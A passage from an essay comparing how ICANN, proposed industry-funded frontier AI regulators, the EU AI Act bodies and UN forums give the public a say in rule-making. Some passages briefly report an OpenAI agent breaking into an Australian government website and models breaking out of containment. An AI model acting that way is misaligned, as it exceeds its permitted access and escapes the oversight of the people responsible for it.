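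Charities and digital-rights groups campaigned against the sale because they feared that a commercial owner would raise prices or give in more easily to pressure to take websites down. Ethos offered to limit price increases to an average of 10% a year for eight years, so registrants might have regained a form of the cap, but only by accepting the sale.

The registry's contract required ICANN's consent to a change of control, so the board could block the sale, although it could not control prices once the caps were gone. On 15 April 2020 California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, whose office supervises the state's charitable corporations, including ICANN, urged ICANN to reject the sale. On 30 April the board refused consent. It objected to replacing a non-profit operator with one that had to serve investors, and to the $360 million of debt the deal would have placed on the registry.

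The refusal was the biggest victory for .org users, but they could not have forced it. They had no vote on the sale and brought no case, and the Empowered Community had no power to reject it. The attorney general's letter probably influenced the board, since he could investigate ICANN and the board refused two weeks later. But the letter may not have been decisive, because the campaign had already been running for five months and the debt alone was a good reason to refuse.

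Thousands of comments failed to change ICANN's decision in 2019, but a public campaign succeeded in 2020, probably more because of the decision-maker's position than the strength of public feeling. In 2019 the staff were renewing a contract and could treat the comments as one more input. In 2020 the board had to decide openly whether to approve a sale, under scrutiny from California's attorney general. Most .org holders live outside California, so they had no say in choosing the attorney general either.

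### Do the winners walk away with nothing?

*The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory* (Bekele, 2026), a reply to an essay on AI governance, argues that the system fails to give claimants a meaningful remedy even when they win. It cites .africa, Dot Registry, Namecheap, .amazon and .persiangulf as evidence. Sophia Bekele founded DotConnectAfrica, which won its case over .africa but did not get the domain ending. Bekele therefore has a strong personal stake in this view, but also knows the process first-hand.

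The account is right about three of the cases. DotConnectAfrica, Dot Registry and Namecheap all won rulings, but none got what it wanted. ICANN did respond to DotConnectAfrica's win, and Domain Mondo (2015) reproduces the board's resolution, passed within days, to resume evaluating the application. But the application then failed because too few African governments supported it.

The .amazon case is weaker evidence because Amazon got the domain. Bekele is right that this took years and involved a dispute among several countries, but the case does not belong with those in which the challenger won and gained nothing.

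The Gulf Cooperation Council brought the .persiangulf case and won. Bekele wrongly writes that the case ended in January 2026 because the claimant had not legally existed since 2018, and that nobody had noticed. The claimant that had ceased to exist was GCCIX, a Bahraini company that wanted to run .gcc. A panellist dismissed its case in February 2025, as Murphy reported in *ICANN wins IRP because complainant literally doesn't exist* (2025). GCCIX appealed, and Bekele's date may be when the appeal ended. ICANN had noticed the problem a year before the dismissal, when it raised the company's status in its *Motion to Dismiss Second Amended IRP Request* (2024) and complained that GCCIX had never produced the documents ICANN asked for.

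A second article, Bekele's *ICANN Accountability Without gTLD Remedies Is Just Documentation* (CircleID, September 2026), makes a better argument. After winning its review, DotConnectAfrica sued in a California court. The court barred the suit because DotConnectAfrica had told the review panel that it could not sue. The rule it applied, judicial estoppel, stops people from winning one case with a claim and then arguing the opposite in another. According to Bekele, ICANN told the court that DotConnectAfrica should have started a second review. But when Altanovo did start a second review over .web, ICANN argued that the panel could not order the result Altanovo wanted. ICANN's position thus left both claimants without a forum that could award them the domain ending they wanted.

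ICANN can reasonably reply that a panel decides whether ICANN followed its rules, and that a breach in handling an application does not prove the applicant deserved to succeed. Similarly, courts that review government agencies often find a fault in the procedure and send the decision back, and the agency may lawfully reach the same conclusion again.

But courts can usually set aside a faulty decision while the agency reconsiders it, which Namecheap's panel could not do. The uncapped contracts stayed in force for the more than five years between their signing and the board's final decision, and by then the board would have had to persuade two companies to give up something they already had. A new decision helps the winner much less when the old one has stayed in effect. Bekele is therefore right that the remedy is weak, although "winning meant nothing", which was said of Dot Registry, is too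 strong for the cases as a whole.

ICANN has also changed course without losing a case. It holds about $220 million from auctions of new domain endings, which it is giving away in grants. ICANN's community wanted to stop rejected grant applicants from using the review procedures, so that the money would not go to lawyers. The board proposed a much wider bylaw amendment, which would have made it easier to exclude other programmes from review later.

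Trademark owners in the generic-names organisation filed a request for reconsideration over how the board had handled the matter. The board's committee dismissed the request, ruling that the owners were only speculating about future harm. The group asked others to join the request, but one of its members told the council that "no one had the finances to do it".

The amendment still failed, because it changed a fundamental bylaw and so needed the Empowered Community's approval. In May 2024 director Becky Burr told the generic-names council that the text was "not going to pass the Empowered Community". The board replaced it with one that covered only the grants, and the community approved that version in January 2025. This is much better evidence of deterrence than the community's two failed petitions, because a director said why the board was backing down.

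However, ALAC, the users' own committee, had supported the board's wider amendment, which every other group opposed. The amendment would have made it easier for ICANN to close the two procedures that an individual user can start alone.

### What an individual user can expect

These procedures do better on *remedy* than anything else ICANN has offered users. Users who are directly harmed have a right to complain, and in the IRP the people who decide the case do not work for ICANN and their finding binds it. The weakness is that ICANN usually decides for itself how to put things right after a finding.

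The requirement to show direct harm favours companies that lose a contract over users who each lose a little. For a user with a single .info name, the registrar is now charged $8.16 more a year than in 2019. If a review cost $1 million in legal fees, that would equal the yearly increase on more than 120,000 names, and the claimant would still have to show that a breach of the bylaws caused the increase. The .name registrants were in a better position because each could lose something irreplaceable and a request for reconsideration was free.

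The two procedures require very different resources. A careful person can write a 25-page reconsideration request without a lawyer, but few people could run an IRP alone. The bylaws require ICANN to look for ways to help non-profits and others who could not otherwise afford one. Waiving the filing fee helps only a little, because the fee is a small part of the cost.

Users have some influence over the *agenda*, because a valid request obliges the board to answer a complaint by a fixed date. But they can only question whether ICANN followed its rules, so they cannot challenge a policy that is legal but bad for users. Neither procedure gives them a *vote*. They have some *choice* of who decides an IRP, since the claimant picks one of the three panellists and ALAC helps nominate the pool, but the board decides every request for reconsideration.

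ALAC could bring a case on users' behalf. The bylaws let advisory committees bring claims and bar ICANN from objecting that they are not legal persons. ALAC would have to show that the breach had directly harmed it, and unless two other groups supported it, it would have to pay for its own lawyers.

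## Who would sit on the proposed industry-funded bodies for frontier AI?

During 2026 companies, officials and lawyers produced several plans for industry-funded AI bodies, most of them modelled on FINRA. None reserves a board seat for people who use AI or live with its effects. ICANN took years to give users a committee, a board seat and a share in a few legal powers. The planners of the AI bodies can still decide who will have a place, as ICANN's founders could in 1998.

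### From Google's paper to SAFA

In early summer 2026, the US government was deciding case by case which of the strongest models companies could release. After Anthropic released Fable 5, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it, as Thomas recounts in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating without any established rules, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. Hoping to avoid the same treatment, OpenAI agreed to offer GPT-5.6 at first only to partners the government had vetted. The government later lifted both restrictions, but few people wanted to go through the process again.

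Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (June 2026) proposed a frontier AI regulatory organisation, or FARO. This private, industry-funded body would write and enforce binding rules, and a government agency would hold a veto. Every company that had developed a frontier model would become a member. The board would have "a combination of independent directors and industry representatives", but Google did not say how many of each there would be or who would choose them.

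Each developer would publish its own safety framework and hire an auditor once a year to check whether it had followed the framework. The developer could fix problems before the auditor finished the report, which would go to the FARO in confidence. Google wants this confidentiality because a report could expose security weaknesses and trade secrets. That justifies withholding some details, but Google did not propose a public summary either, so outsiders would know what each company had promised but not whether it had done it.

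Google also limited the FARO to dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Existing laws and separate policies would cover job losses, invasions of privacy and chatbots that harm children. A sensible argument for this division is that weapons specialists are poor judges of children's apps. But the division would leave the subjects ordinary users are most likely to raise outside the new body's work.

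In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis called for an American standards body "much like" FINRA, funded mostly by industry. Developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before being sold in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

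Hassabis wanted independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers on the board. He told Axios that independent members, including Turing Award winners, should be in the majority, and that industry and government should also have seats. He did not explain who would appoint the members.

His essay ends with larger questions, such as what values people want to live by, which he thinks "cannot and should not be left to technologists alone". He expects society to take these up after the technical problems. But a body that could keep a model off the market, or slow a whole industry, would already settle some of them. For example, after tests had estimated how much a model would help someone make a toxin, the body would still have to decide how much of that risk to accept for the sake of faster medical research.

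According to Thomas, Bloomberg reported days later that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a similar regulator, which would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Stan writes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) that a draft executive order then failed to win enough support inside the administration.

*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of the same reporting by 李, gives a more specific reason. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had publicly opposed the plan, and the White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before it did more. If that is right, two company heads helped stop a regulator that would have affected their own businesses.

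On 15 September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. They planned to call it SAFA.

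SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, and accredit auditors. It would also spell out how companies should carry out their existing promises. Its planners had not decided whether it should test models itself, or how it would divide that work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre.

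However, 李 lists several people the planners were considering for posts such as chief executive and chair, including Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who led the White House science office under President Biden. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded the non-profit model evaluator METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The planners had not yet approached everyone on the list.

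These are serious candidates, and several have good reputations that could suffer if SAFA turned out to be a front for the companies. But the founding companies' working group drew up the list. Christiano's position also shows how hard it is to find experts without ties to the industry. His seat at the foundation doesn't necessarily disqualify him as an adviser, though it would be awkward for an independent governor.

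Rival developers have complained about being excluded. The planners expected Meta and many open-source developers to fall outside the first round of evaluations, and had not decided who could become a member. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. In a blog post quoted by The Straits Times, he wrote that the real dispute was over who writes the rules and whose interests they protect. Gomez has a commercial reason to raise that question, but it is equally valid from people who don't develop AI.

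### The most detailed design

Mark Thomas, a Harvard law graduate, proposed a FINRA for AI in April, before any of the companies did. His July article in the legal journal Lawfare covers much of what Google and Hassabis left unspecified.

Membership would be compulsory for any company with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. That threshold would apply until the supervising agency could replace it with a test of what models can do. Foreign developers would have to obey the rules but would have no votes or board seats. Every rule would need approval from the supervising agency, which would probably be an enlarged CAISI. The agency could also demand a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and write its own if the body failed to respond adequately.

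Member companies would elect the industry governors. Independent governors, who could have no material business relationship with a member, would outnumber the industry governors by two or three. A nominating committee with an independent majority would propose each new independent governor, who would need the support of most industry governors and most sitting independent governors. The supervisor could veto the result. Only the board could remove a governor, and terms would last more than four years.

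Thomas wants this protection partly because *Trump v. Slaughter* lets the president remove the leaders of independent agencies at will. The president could not remove the members of a private board. The double approval is meant to find independent governors whom the industry respects, but it also lets the industry keep out anyone it dislikes. On a board like FINRA's, five of the ten industry governors could block any candidate.

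Other people would have a say only at the start, because no board would yet exist to choose the first independent governors. Congress could name them, or a committee drawn from industry, the supervisor, civil society and politics could select them. That committee is the only place where Thomas gives civil-society groups a part in choosing anyone, and its work would end once the first board took office.

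The body's staff would examine how developers choose data, train models and monitor them after release. Even models that a company uses only internally would have to pass safety evaluations. Staff would try to settle disputes first, and a developer that lost a formal ruling could appeal to the board, then to the supervisor and finally to a federal court.

Thomas would pay for all this with a levy on companies that supply computing power, which would "pass the cost through to all consumers". This would prevent any single developer from threatening to withhold the body's money. But AI users would be paying for the regulator, much as people who buy domain names help pay for ICANN, and would have no say in how it spends the money.

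### One accord with two names

On 29 September, five days after news of SAFA's plans broke, President Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is simply the administration's new name for AI. The companies promised four layers of control, as Mascellino describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026):

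- Each company will monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and prevent them from breaking into other systems.
- An internal team will check that these controls work.
- An outside auditor or evaluator will check them too.
- An independent committee of the company's own board will receive the reports and make sure that someone fixes the problems.

Some accounts instead describe a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which is almost certainly the accord under another title. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that the same six companies signed it after the same meeting, and the four points match. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) also describes a voluntary document from the White House and leading AI companies. The reported lengths are also consistent,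 since *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) calls it one page and Mascellino counts two, including a page of signatures. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a Center for AI Safety newsletter, likewise describes a single new document with six signatories.

The accord sets up no new organisation, so it has no seats. The independent directors it relies on sit on the companies' boards and owe their duties to those companies. The companies did not promise to publish the auditors' findings, and they face no penalty for breaking the promises they did make, which Trump called "morally binding".

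The six companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Zuckerberg and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, both called the accord "a start", though they had very different views on regulation. The heads of two signatories, Meta and Nvidia, had opposed a new regulator, which suggests that the accord was about as much as all six would accept.

The public had even less information in August, when the White House and leading companies agreed on a voluntary framework for frontier models. The government did not publish the framework, as the title of Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) indicates, so outsiders could not object to particular rules.

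| | Google | Hassabis | Thomas | SAFA, as reported in September | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board seats | Independent and industry directors, no numbers | Independent majority, plus industry, government and open-source developers | Two or three more independent than industry governors | Not reported | No new board |
| Who chooses | Not stated | Not stated | Members elect industry governors; the board picks independent ones | Working group is discussing leaders | Each company |
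| Funding | Industry | Mostly industry | Levy on suppliers of computing power | Not reported | Each company |
| Enforcement | Binding rules, with a government veto | Voluntary at first, then a condition of release | Tests, sanctions and a supervisor able to act directly | Not set out | None |
| Published findings | Audit reports stay confidential | Developers encouraged to publish technical details | Not stated | Not reported | None promised |
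| Appeals | Not stated | Not stated | Developers can go to the board, the supervisor and a court | Not reported | None |

The most damaging gap may be that Thomas worked out how a developer could contest a finding but not how anyone else would learn of it. The .name registrants could object to VeriSign's plan because they learned that it threatened addresses they used. But someone harmed by a weak safety test might never know the test had taken place.

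### What Anthropic and OpenAI asked for

SAFA differs from what each of its three founders first proposed. Amodei wanted a public agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, with power to block unsafe models. Axios thought he and Hassabis differed mainly over who should hold the authority. That difference matters a lot to the public, because people can pressure an agency through Congress and the courts in ways that do not work on a private board.

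OpenAI published its own plan on 2 June. According to Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the plan included "reverse federalism", in which federal law would adopt recent and pending state laws. OpenAI also wanted to build on CAISI's expertise, and Thomas agreed that CAISI's expertise was the right place to start. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argued that openness "supports independent scrutiny" and that regulation should not lock today's industry structure into law. A federal testing centre could serve both aims if it published its results.

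By July, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the three chief executives all wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release, under one system, with the United States setting the terms. They also envisioned a body that could limit access to dangerous models. These points cover how strict the system should be and which country should lead it, but not how the public would take part.

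Stan reports that the companies first wanted federal oversight for their joint body and dropped it only when the executive order stalled, so it would be unfair to conclude that they set out to avoid government. Waiting for Congress could have left them with no common standards. Still, a substitute for a public regulator needs other ways of answering to the public, and the companies have so far published none for SAFA.

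### How FINRA chooses its public governors

FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 industry governors, the balance that Thomas recommends. Under FINRA's by-laws, member firms elect seven of the industry governors, with separate seats for small, medium-sized and large firms. The board appoints the public governors from candidates that its nominating committee recommends. Investors, whom the rules are meant to protect, do not vote for any of the governors.

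The Public Investors Arbitration Bar Association, whose members represent investors in disputes with brokers, has complained that many of FINRA's public governors have ties to the financial industry. Hester Peirce, who later became an SEC commissioner, argued in 2015 that FINRA was no longer really self-regulatory, because the industry did not control its board, and that it also lacked the checks that apply to a government agency. Both criticisms could be right, since a governor may have ties to finance and still not answer to the brokers.

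Neither complaint shows how public governors behave on the board. FINRA's board meets in private, so outsiders cannot easily compare how public and industry governors vote. ICANN has to publish its directors' votes. An AI body that wanted people to trust its independent governors could easily start by publishing how all its governors vote.

Much of FINRA's accountability comes from the SEC. The commission invites public comment on most of FINRA's rules and must approve them before they take effect. Thomas notes that it can also add to or delete from the rules. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the commission and then to a court.

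This supervision was once much lighter. Frazier (2026) writes in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* that Congress largely left the stock exchanges to govern themselves when it set up the system in 1934. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, compared the government's power to a loaded shotgun kept behind the door. Self-regulation proved inadequate, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more power to review and change private rules.

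Frazier thinks courts would insist on close government supervision of an AI version too, because a body that can keep a model off the market holds so much power. In a case brought by the brokerage Alpine Securities, a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast procedure before the SEC had reviewed the decision. But every extra review takes away some of the speed that made self-regulation attractive.

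He proposes several small private evaluators, each under an agency that knows its field, such as health or cybersecurity. Government would keep the coercive decisions or review them promptly before they took effect. This could suit the public better than one powerful private board, because a public official would be responsible for the most serious choices. But patient and consumer groups would have to follow several bodies instead of one, which would be difficult for those with few staff.

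When something goes wrong, the SEC's supervision of FINRA helps brokers more than investors. Alpine Securities was a FINRA member defending its right to do business. An investor who thinks FINRA let a dishonest broker off lightly has no equivalent appeal, and courts generally protect FINRA from claims for damages over its regulatory work. Investors do gain a public authority that can overrule FINRA. SAFA's founders have copied FINRA's form without putting it under such an authority.

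### Small customers at the electricity regulator

Google also cites the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces standards for the power grid. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission supervises it in the United States. NERC's trustees, apart from its president, are independent of the industry. A Member Representatives Committee elects them, whereas FINRA's public governors help choose their own successors.

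NERC's bylaws divide the committee's seats among sectors such as private utilities, city-owned utilities and electricity traders. Small electricity customers have their own sector, with two representatives. Organisations that represent households can join it, including the state consumer advocates who argue against rises in electricity prices.

Two representatives on a committee of more than twenty cannot decide who becomes a trustee. Most households have never heard of the committee and did not choose the people who speak for them there. The sector resembles At-Large in that organisations stand between users and the decision. But customers' representatives do vote on who runs NERC, and no investor has such a vote at FINRA.

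Thomas borrowed from NERC too, though not its sector for small customers. He would have every developer name safety officers, who would form a committee modelled on one of NERC's technical committees, with direct access to the board. This is a good idea, because staff who see a danger inside their own company could report it elsewhere.

### Independent governors and user seats

An independent governor and the holder of a user seat may be equally honest and well informed, but they answer to different people. A person without business ties to AI companies may have no ties to the public either.

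Suppose an AI body appoints a retired judge as an independent governor. She reads everything and votes to exempt a class of models from testing because she believes the tests are wasteful. If the public disagrees, nobody outside the board can ask her to explain or refuse her a second term. A federation of consumer groups could do both if it had chosen her, though she might still vote the same way and be right.

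An independent governor's seat is harder for one organised group to capture than an elected one. In ICANN's election, 67 votes were enough to choose a director for Africa. Independent governors can look after people who are not users, such as a laboratory's neighbours or the victims of a cyberattack, whom a governor chosen by AI companies' customers might neglect. Thomas also points out that testing for biological and cyber dangers involves secrets that only people with security clearances may see.

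Secrecy is a weaker argument against user representatives than it first appears. Thomas thinks governors should approve rules and judge disputes, and leave drafting and testing to the staff. He wants governors with judgement and political skill, and does not expect them to be eminent scientists. Users' organisations could find such people, and a candidate who needed a clearance could apply after being chosen. Keeping some test results secret is also no reason to hide how often companies fail, or how the board voted on a deadline for reporting accidents.

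An AI body would probably require every governor to put the body's interests first, as ICANN does with its At-Large director, so a user seat would not guarantee users a spokesperson. But users could choose and replace the person in that seat, which they could not do with an independent governor chosen by the board.

### Putting SAFA and Thomas's design to the test

| Question | SAFA, as reported in September | Thomas's design |
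|---|---|---|
| Choice | The founders' working group is considering leaders | Civil-society groups may help to choose the first independent governors; the public cannot remove them |
| Agenda | No public route reported | The supervisor can demand a rule; the public cannot |
| Vote | No user seat reported | No user seat; the supervisor approves every rule |
| Means | No money for public groups reported | A levy pays for the body, with nothing set aside for public groups |
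| Remedy | None reported | Developers can appeal; the public can comment on the supervisor's demands |

Under Thomas's design, a nurse who believes that developers report too few of the errors their models make in hospitals could write to the supervisor, which could order the private body to propose a stricter rule. The law would require public comment on that order, so her evidence would go on record, and the supervisor would have to give its reasons. But she could not force the supervisor to start this process, and if the private body closed an investigation into a developer, she would have no right to appeal.

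This is more than ICANN's public comment process gives users, because an official with power over the rule-maker might read the comment. But nearly all of the improvement comes from the government's role, so it depends on who runs the government. Thomas proposes long terms for the board to protect it from a hostile president, but those terms would also protect it from a public that had lost confidence in it.

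Under SAFA's plan, the nurse would have to persuade the companies. They might listen, since they have reason to fear an accident and need the public's trust, but they would be free not to. The founders may still settle some of the plan's missing details before SAFA opens, and they could give her more power.

SAFA would also begin with fewer outside checks than ICANN had. The reports on it do not mention a government that could withdraw its authority, as the Commerce Department once could with ICANN, or a community with powers over its board.

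SAFA's power over the companies is also uncertain. A registry cannot realistically leave ICANN's root, but a developer that left SAFA could keep selling its models unless customers, insurers or the government refused to deal with it. A user seat would give users little influence if a company could leave over any decision it disliked.

The first board could still matter for a long time. Thomas expects developers that join a voluntary body early to set norms that would probably survive once the law recognised the body. If outsiders wait for that law before asking for seats, the rules and the habit of making them without the public may already be in place.

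## What place do governments and the United Nations give the public in AI rule-making?

The European Union passed its AI Act before the companies organised themselves, and the Act took effect in stages from August 2024. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has an AI Office that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and include frontier models. The Act also set up an advisory forum for interested groups and a panel of scientists.

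### The advisory forum

Under Article 67 of the AI Act, the Commission chooses the forum's members from applicants with "recognised expertise in the field of AI". That excludes most ordinary users, though organisations can speak for them. The Commission must balance commercial and non-commercial interests, and small and large firms. Five official bodies, including the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, have permanent places.

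The European Commission chose the forum's 174 members from more than 700 applications. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil-society group with a member in the forum, counted 36 organisations registered as non-profits. In *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026), ECNL concludes that groups working for rights and the public interest hold only a fifth of the seats. The real share may be lower, since trade associations are often non-profits too. But a low share does not prove that the Commission broke the balance rule, because academics presumably count as non-commercial members.

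Applications to join the forum closed in September 2025, but the Commission did not announce the members until 1 June 2026. In an April open letter to the AI Office, published by ECNL (2026), civil-society groups and researchers complained that they could not find out when the selection would finish. Meanwhile, officials worked on guidelines for banned and high-risk uses, and on amendments to the Act, without the forum's advice.

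The forum has met twice, on 19 June and 16 November. Members adopted rules of procedure and elected two co-chairs, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. One co-chair, from the digital-rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, represents non-commercial members, and the other, from a Portuguese AI company, represents commercial members.

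Nobody has to follow the advice of the EU's advisory forum. The forum may write opinions "at the request of" the Commission or the AI Board, a committee of member states. The Commission must still consult it before requesting new technical standards, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026) explains.

Suppose a parents' group in Porto worries about chatbots that act as companions to lonely teenagers. If it missed the 2025 call for members, it has to persuade an existing member to speak for it. A member could easily have raised this subject in November, because the AI Office had put AI companions on its list of topics. If the group were worried about software that marks school exams, a member could still mention it, but officials would have to request a formal opinion.

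### The scientific panel

The Commission also appointed the 60 experts on the scientific panel in June 2026. They serve in a personal capacity, publish their interests and may not work for an AI provider. They resemble the independent governors that Thomas wants for a private AI body, and none of them holds a seat on behalf of users.

The panel can initiate procedures that the forum cannot. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), a majority of the panel's members (31 of 60) can send the AI Office an unprompted alert about a dangerous model. A third can back a request for information from a developer. If the AI Office refuses the request, it must explain why. It has two weeks to deal with an alert, but may close it without acting, and the regulation does not require it to give reasons. Article 90 of the AI Act likewise provides only that the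 Commission "may" use its powers after an alert.

The parents' group could reach the panel through a hearing. If three panel members ask, the chair may call one to take evidence from outside groups, and the Commission must publish who took part and what the panel concluded.

The AI Act scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which developers lost control of models, and its second regular meeting on 23 November. In between, it contributed questions to the AI Office's formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. These covered every case in which a model had broken out of containment, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The panel's advice is not binding, but it reached these two leading developers within weeks because the AI Office wanted to use it.

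### Who shaped the code of practice?

The AI Act left many details of the duties on general-purpose models to a voluntary code of practice. Companies that do not sign the code must prove in some other way that they obey the Act, which takes more work, according to *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025).

Thirteen independent experts selected by the AI Office led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in four working groups. Interested groups and individual experts could sign up from 30 July to 25 August 2024, and nearly 1,000 people joined the first online meeting that September. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, participants could comment in meetings or in writing within two weeks. They sent 354 written submissions on the first draft.

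Developers could do all this and also met the chairs in separate workshops at each stage. The Commission justified this by saying the code was mainly addressed to developers. Two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, interviewed participants about the effects. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* says that everyone else had to submit questions in advance through an app, where other participants voted on them, and that they could not unmute themselves and could respond to speakers only with emojis.

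The European Commission promised to share the minutes of the developers' workshops with all participants, but the campaigners' sources said they never received them. Civil-society groups got a workshop of their own only after the third draft. One participant said the organisers told them at that point that only minor changes were possible.

Some of these sources were anonymous, and the campaigners were arguing for a position. But the Commission's own timetable confirms that developers had separate workshops from October 2024. Google, by contrast, complained that other participants heavily outnumbered the developers. They did, but a company that can discuss a clause with its drafters needs fewer representatives to influence it.

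The third draft was weaker than the second. It moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the list of risks developers had to assess to an optional list, a change Google and Microsoft had requested in identical wording. It also replaced firm duties on copyright with duties to make "reasonable efforts". 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter to the Commission, objected that measures against child sexual abuse material had become voluntary too.

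The lobbying papers do not prove that the companies caused these changes, since the chairs may have thought the law required only the gravest risks to be mandatory. Several members of the European Parliament who had helped shape the Act disagreed with that reading, complaining that the drafts were "completely reinterpreting and narrowing" what legislators had agreed (ANSA, 2025).

Reporters Without Borders walked out. Other groups stayed because they feared the code would get even worse without them, although one participant said staying allowed the organisers to "rubber stamp" it. Shortly before the end, Nemitz and Oueslati wrote, the Commission showed the latest text only to a few American companies. They cite no document to support this, but Nemitz had recently retired from a senior post at the Commission.

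The final code appeared on 10 July 2025. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the code contained important protections for fundamental rights and copyright, and that developers had "obtained important concessions". The protests therefore probably recovered some of what the third draft had lost.

People who object to the Commission's conduct can complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions but cannot order them to change a decision. Euronews (2025) reported that in June 2025 the two campaign groups announced a complaint about consultants the Commission had hired to support the drafting. One of the firms, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award while helping the AI Office. A professor of public management whom the campaigners consulted said such ties were not automatically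 a conflict of interest.

The Ombudswoman opened another inquiry in February 2026, after a member of the European Parliament complained that the code exempted developers from some of the Act's record-keeping on energy use (Digital Policy Alert, *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*, 2026). She has asked the Commission for clarification.

### A UN meeting that anyone could write to

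The United Nations also has a 40-member scientific panel on AI, co-chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment July to August 2026* (2026), a bulletin from the registry for .de names, describes the panel's first report, published on 1 July. The 50-page report covers topics from AI research to human rights and child protection. In it, the panel warns that by the time policymakers have evidence of a danger, it may be too late to act on it.

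Scientists cannot make that choice alone. The panel presented its report to governments and others at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July.

Governments, companies and civil-society organisations could all attend the UN's dialogue on AI governance. Pielemeier, Hickok and Kakkar (2026) describe the preparations in *As the UN Launches its Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, written just before the meeting. The organisers held closed consultations with governments and open ones for everybody, and invited written proposals on the subjects and the procedure. The programme combined a session for senior government figures with a plenary for all groups. Organisations could also propose side events, but they learned which ones had been accepted too late to arrange travel easily. Outside projects and a German foundation paid for some experts from poorer countries to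 come.

The meeting could not make rules. Its mandate was to discuss cooperation, share good practice and hold "open, transparent and inclusive discussions". Participants called for humans to keep the final say in fields such as policing and health care, but nobody has to act on that. Most of the leading developers are based in the United States, which is the least likely country to take up the Dialogue's ideas because its government rejects the Dialogue. The next meeting is in New York in May 2027.

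At a European conference, people who work on internet governance suggested that the UN panel exchange non-voting liaisons with the advisory group of the Internet Governance Forum, the UN's annual meeting on internet policy (DENIC, *Developments in the internet governance environment April to June 2026*, 2026). These liaisons would work much like ALAC's inside ICANN.

Two other bodies founded that month offer the public less. The AI for Good Global Commission, set up by the UN's telecommunications agency, includes the heads of Amazon and Nvidia and a co-founder of Anthropic, but no one from civil society. China's new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation had 38 member states by the end of August, and its treaty gives a role only to governments.

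### Plans in Britain and Australia

Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models for the government but has no power to block their release. It is a research unit, so the public can influence it mainly through ministers and Parliament. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" between nations, which Britain will seek when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, November 2026), none of which gives the public a seat.

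Australia plans to create a regulator for frontier AI companies. On 18 June an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes health statistics, and the company did not tell the government until September. *Australia to launch AI safety regulator* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the regulator in response on 10 November. It would enforce standards on every frontier AI company that wants to operate in the country, with financial penalties and a duty to report incidents quickly. The announcement dealt with companies' obligations, and no public seat on the regulator has emerged so far.

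### The five-part test

The British and Australian plans are not yet detailed enough to score. The other arrangements score highest on means, because taking part was free and often possible from home.

| Question | EU advisory forum | EU code of practice | UN Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
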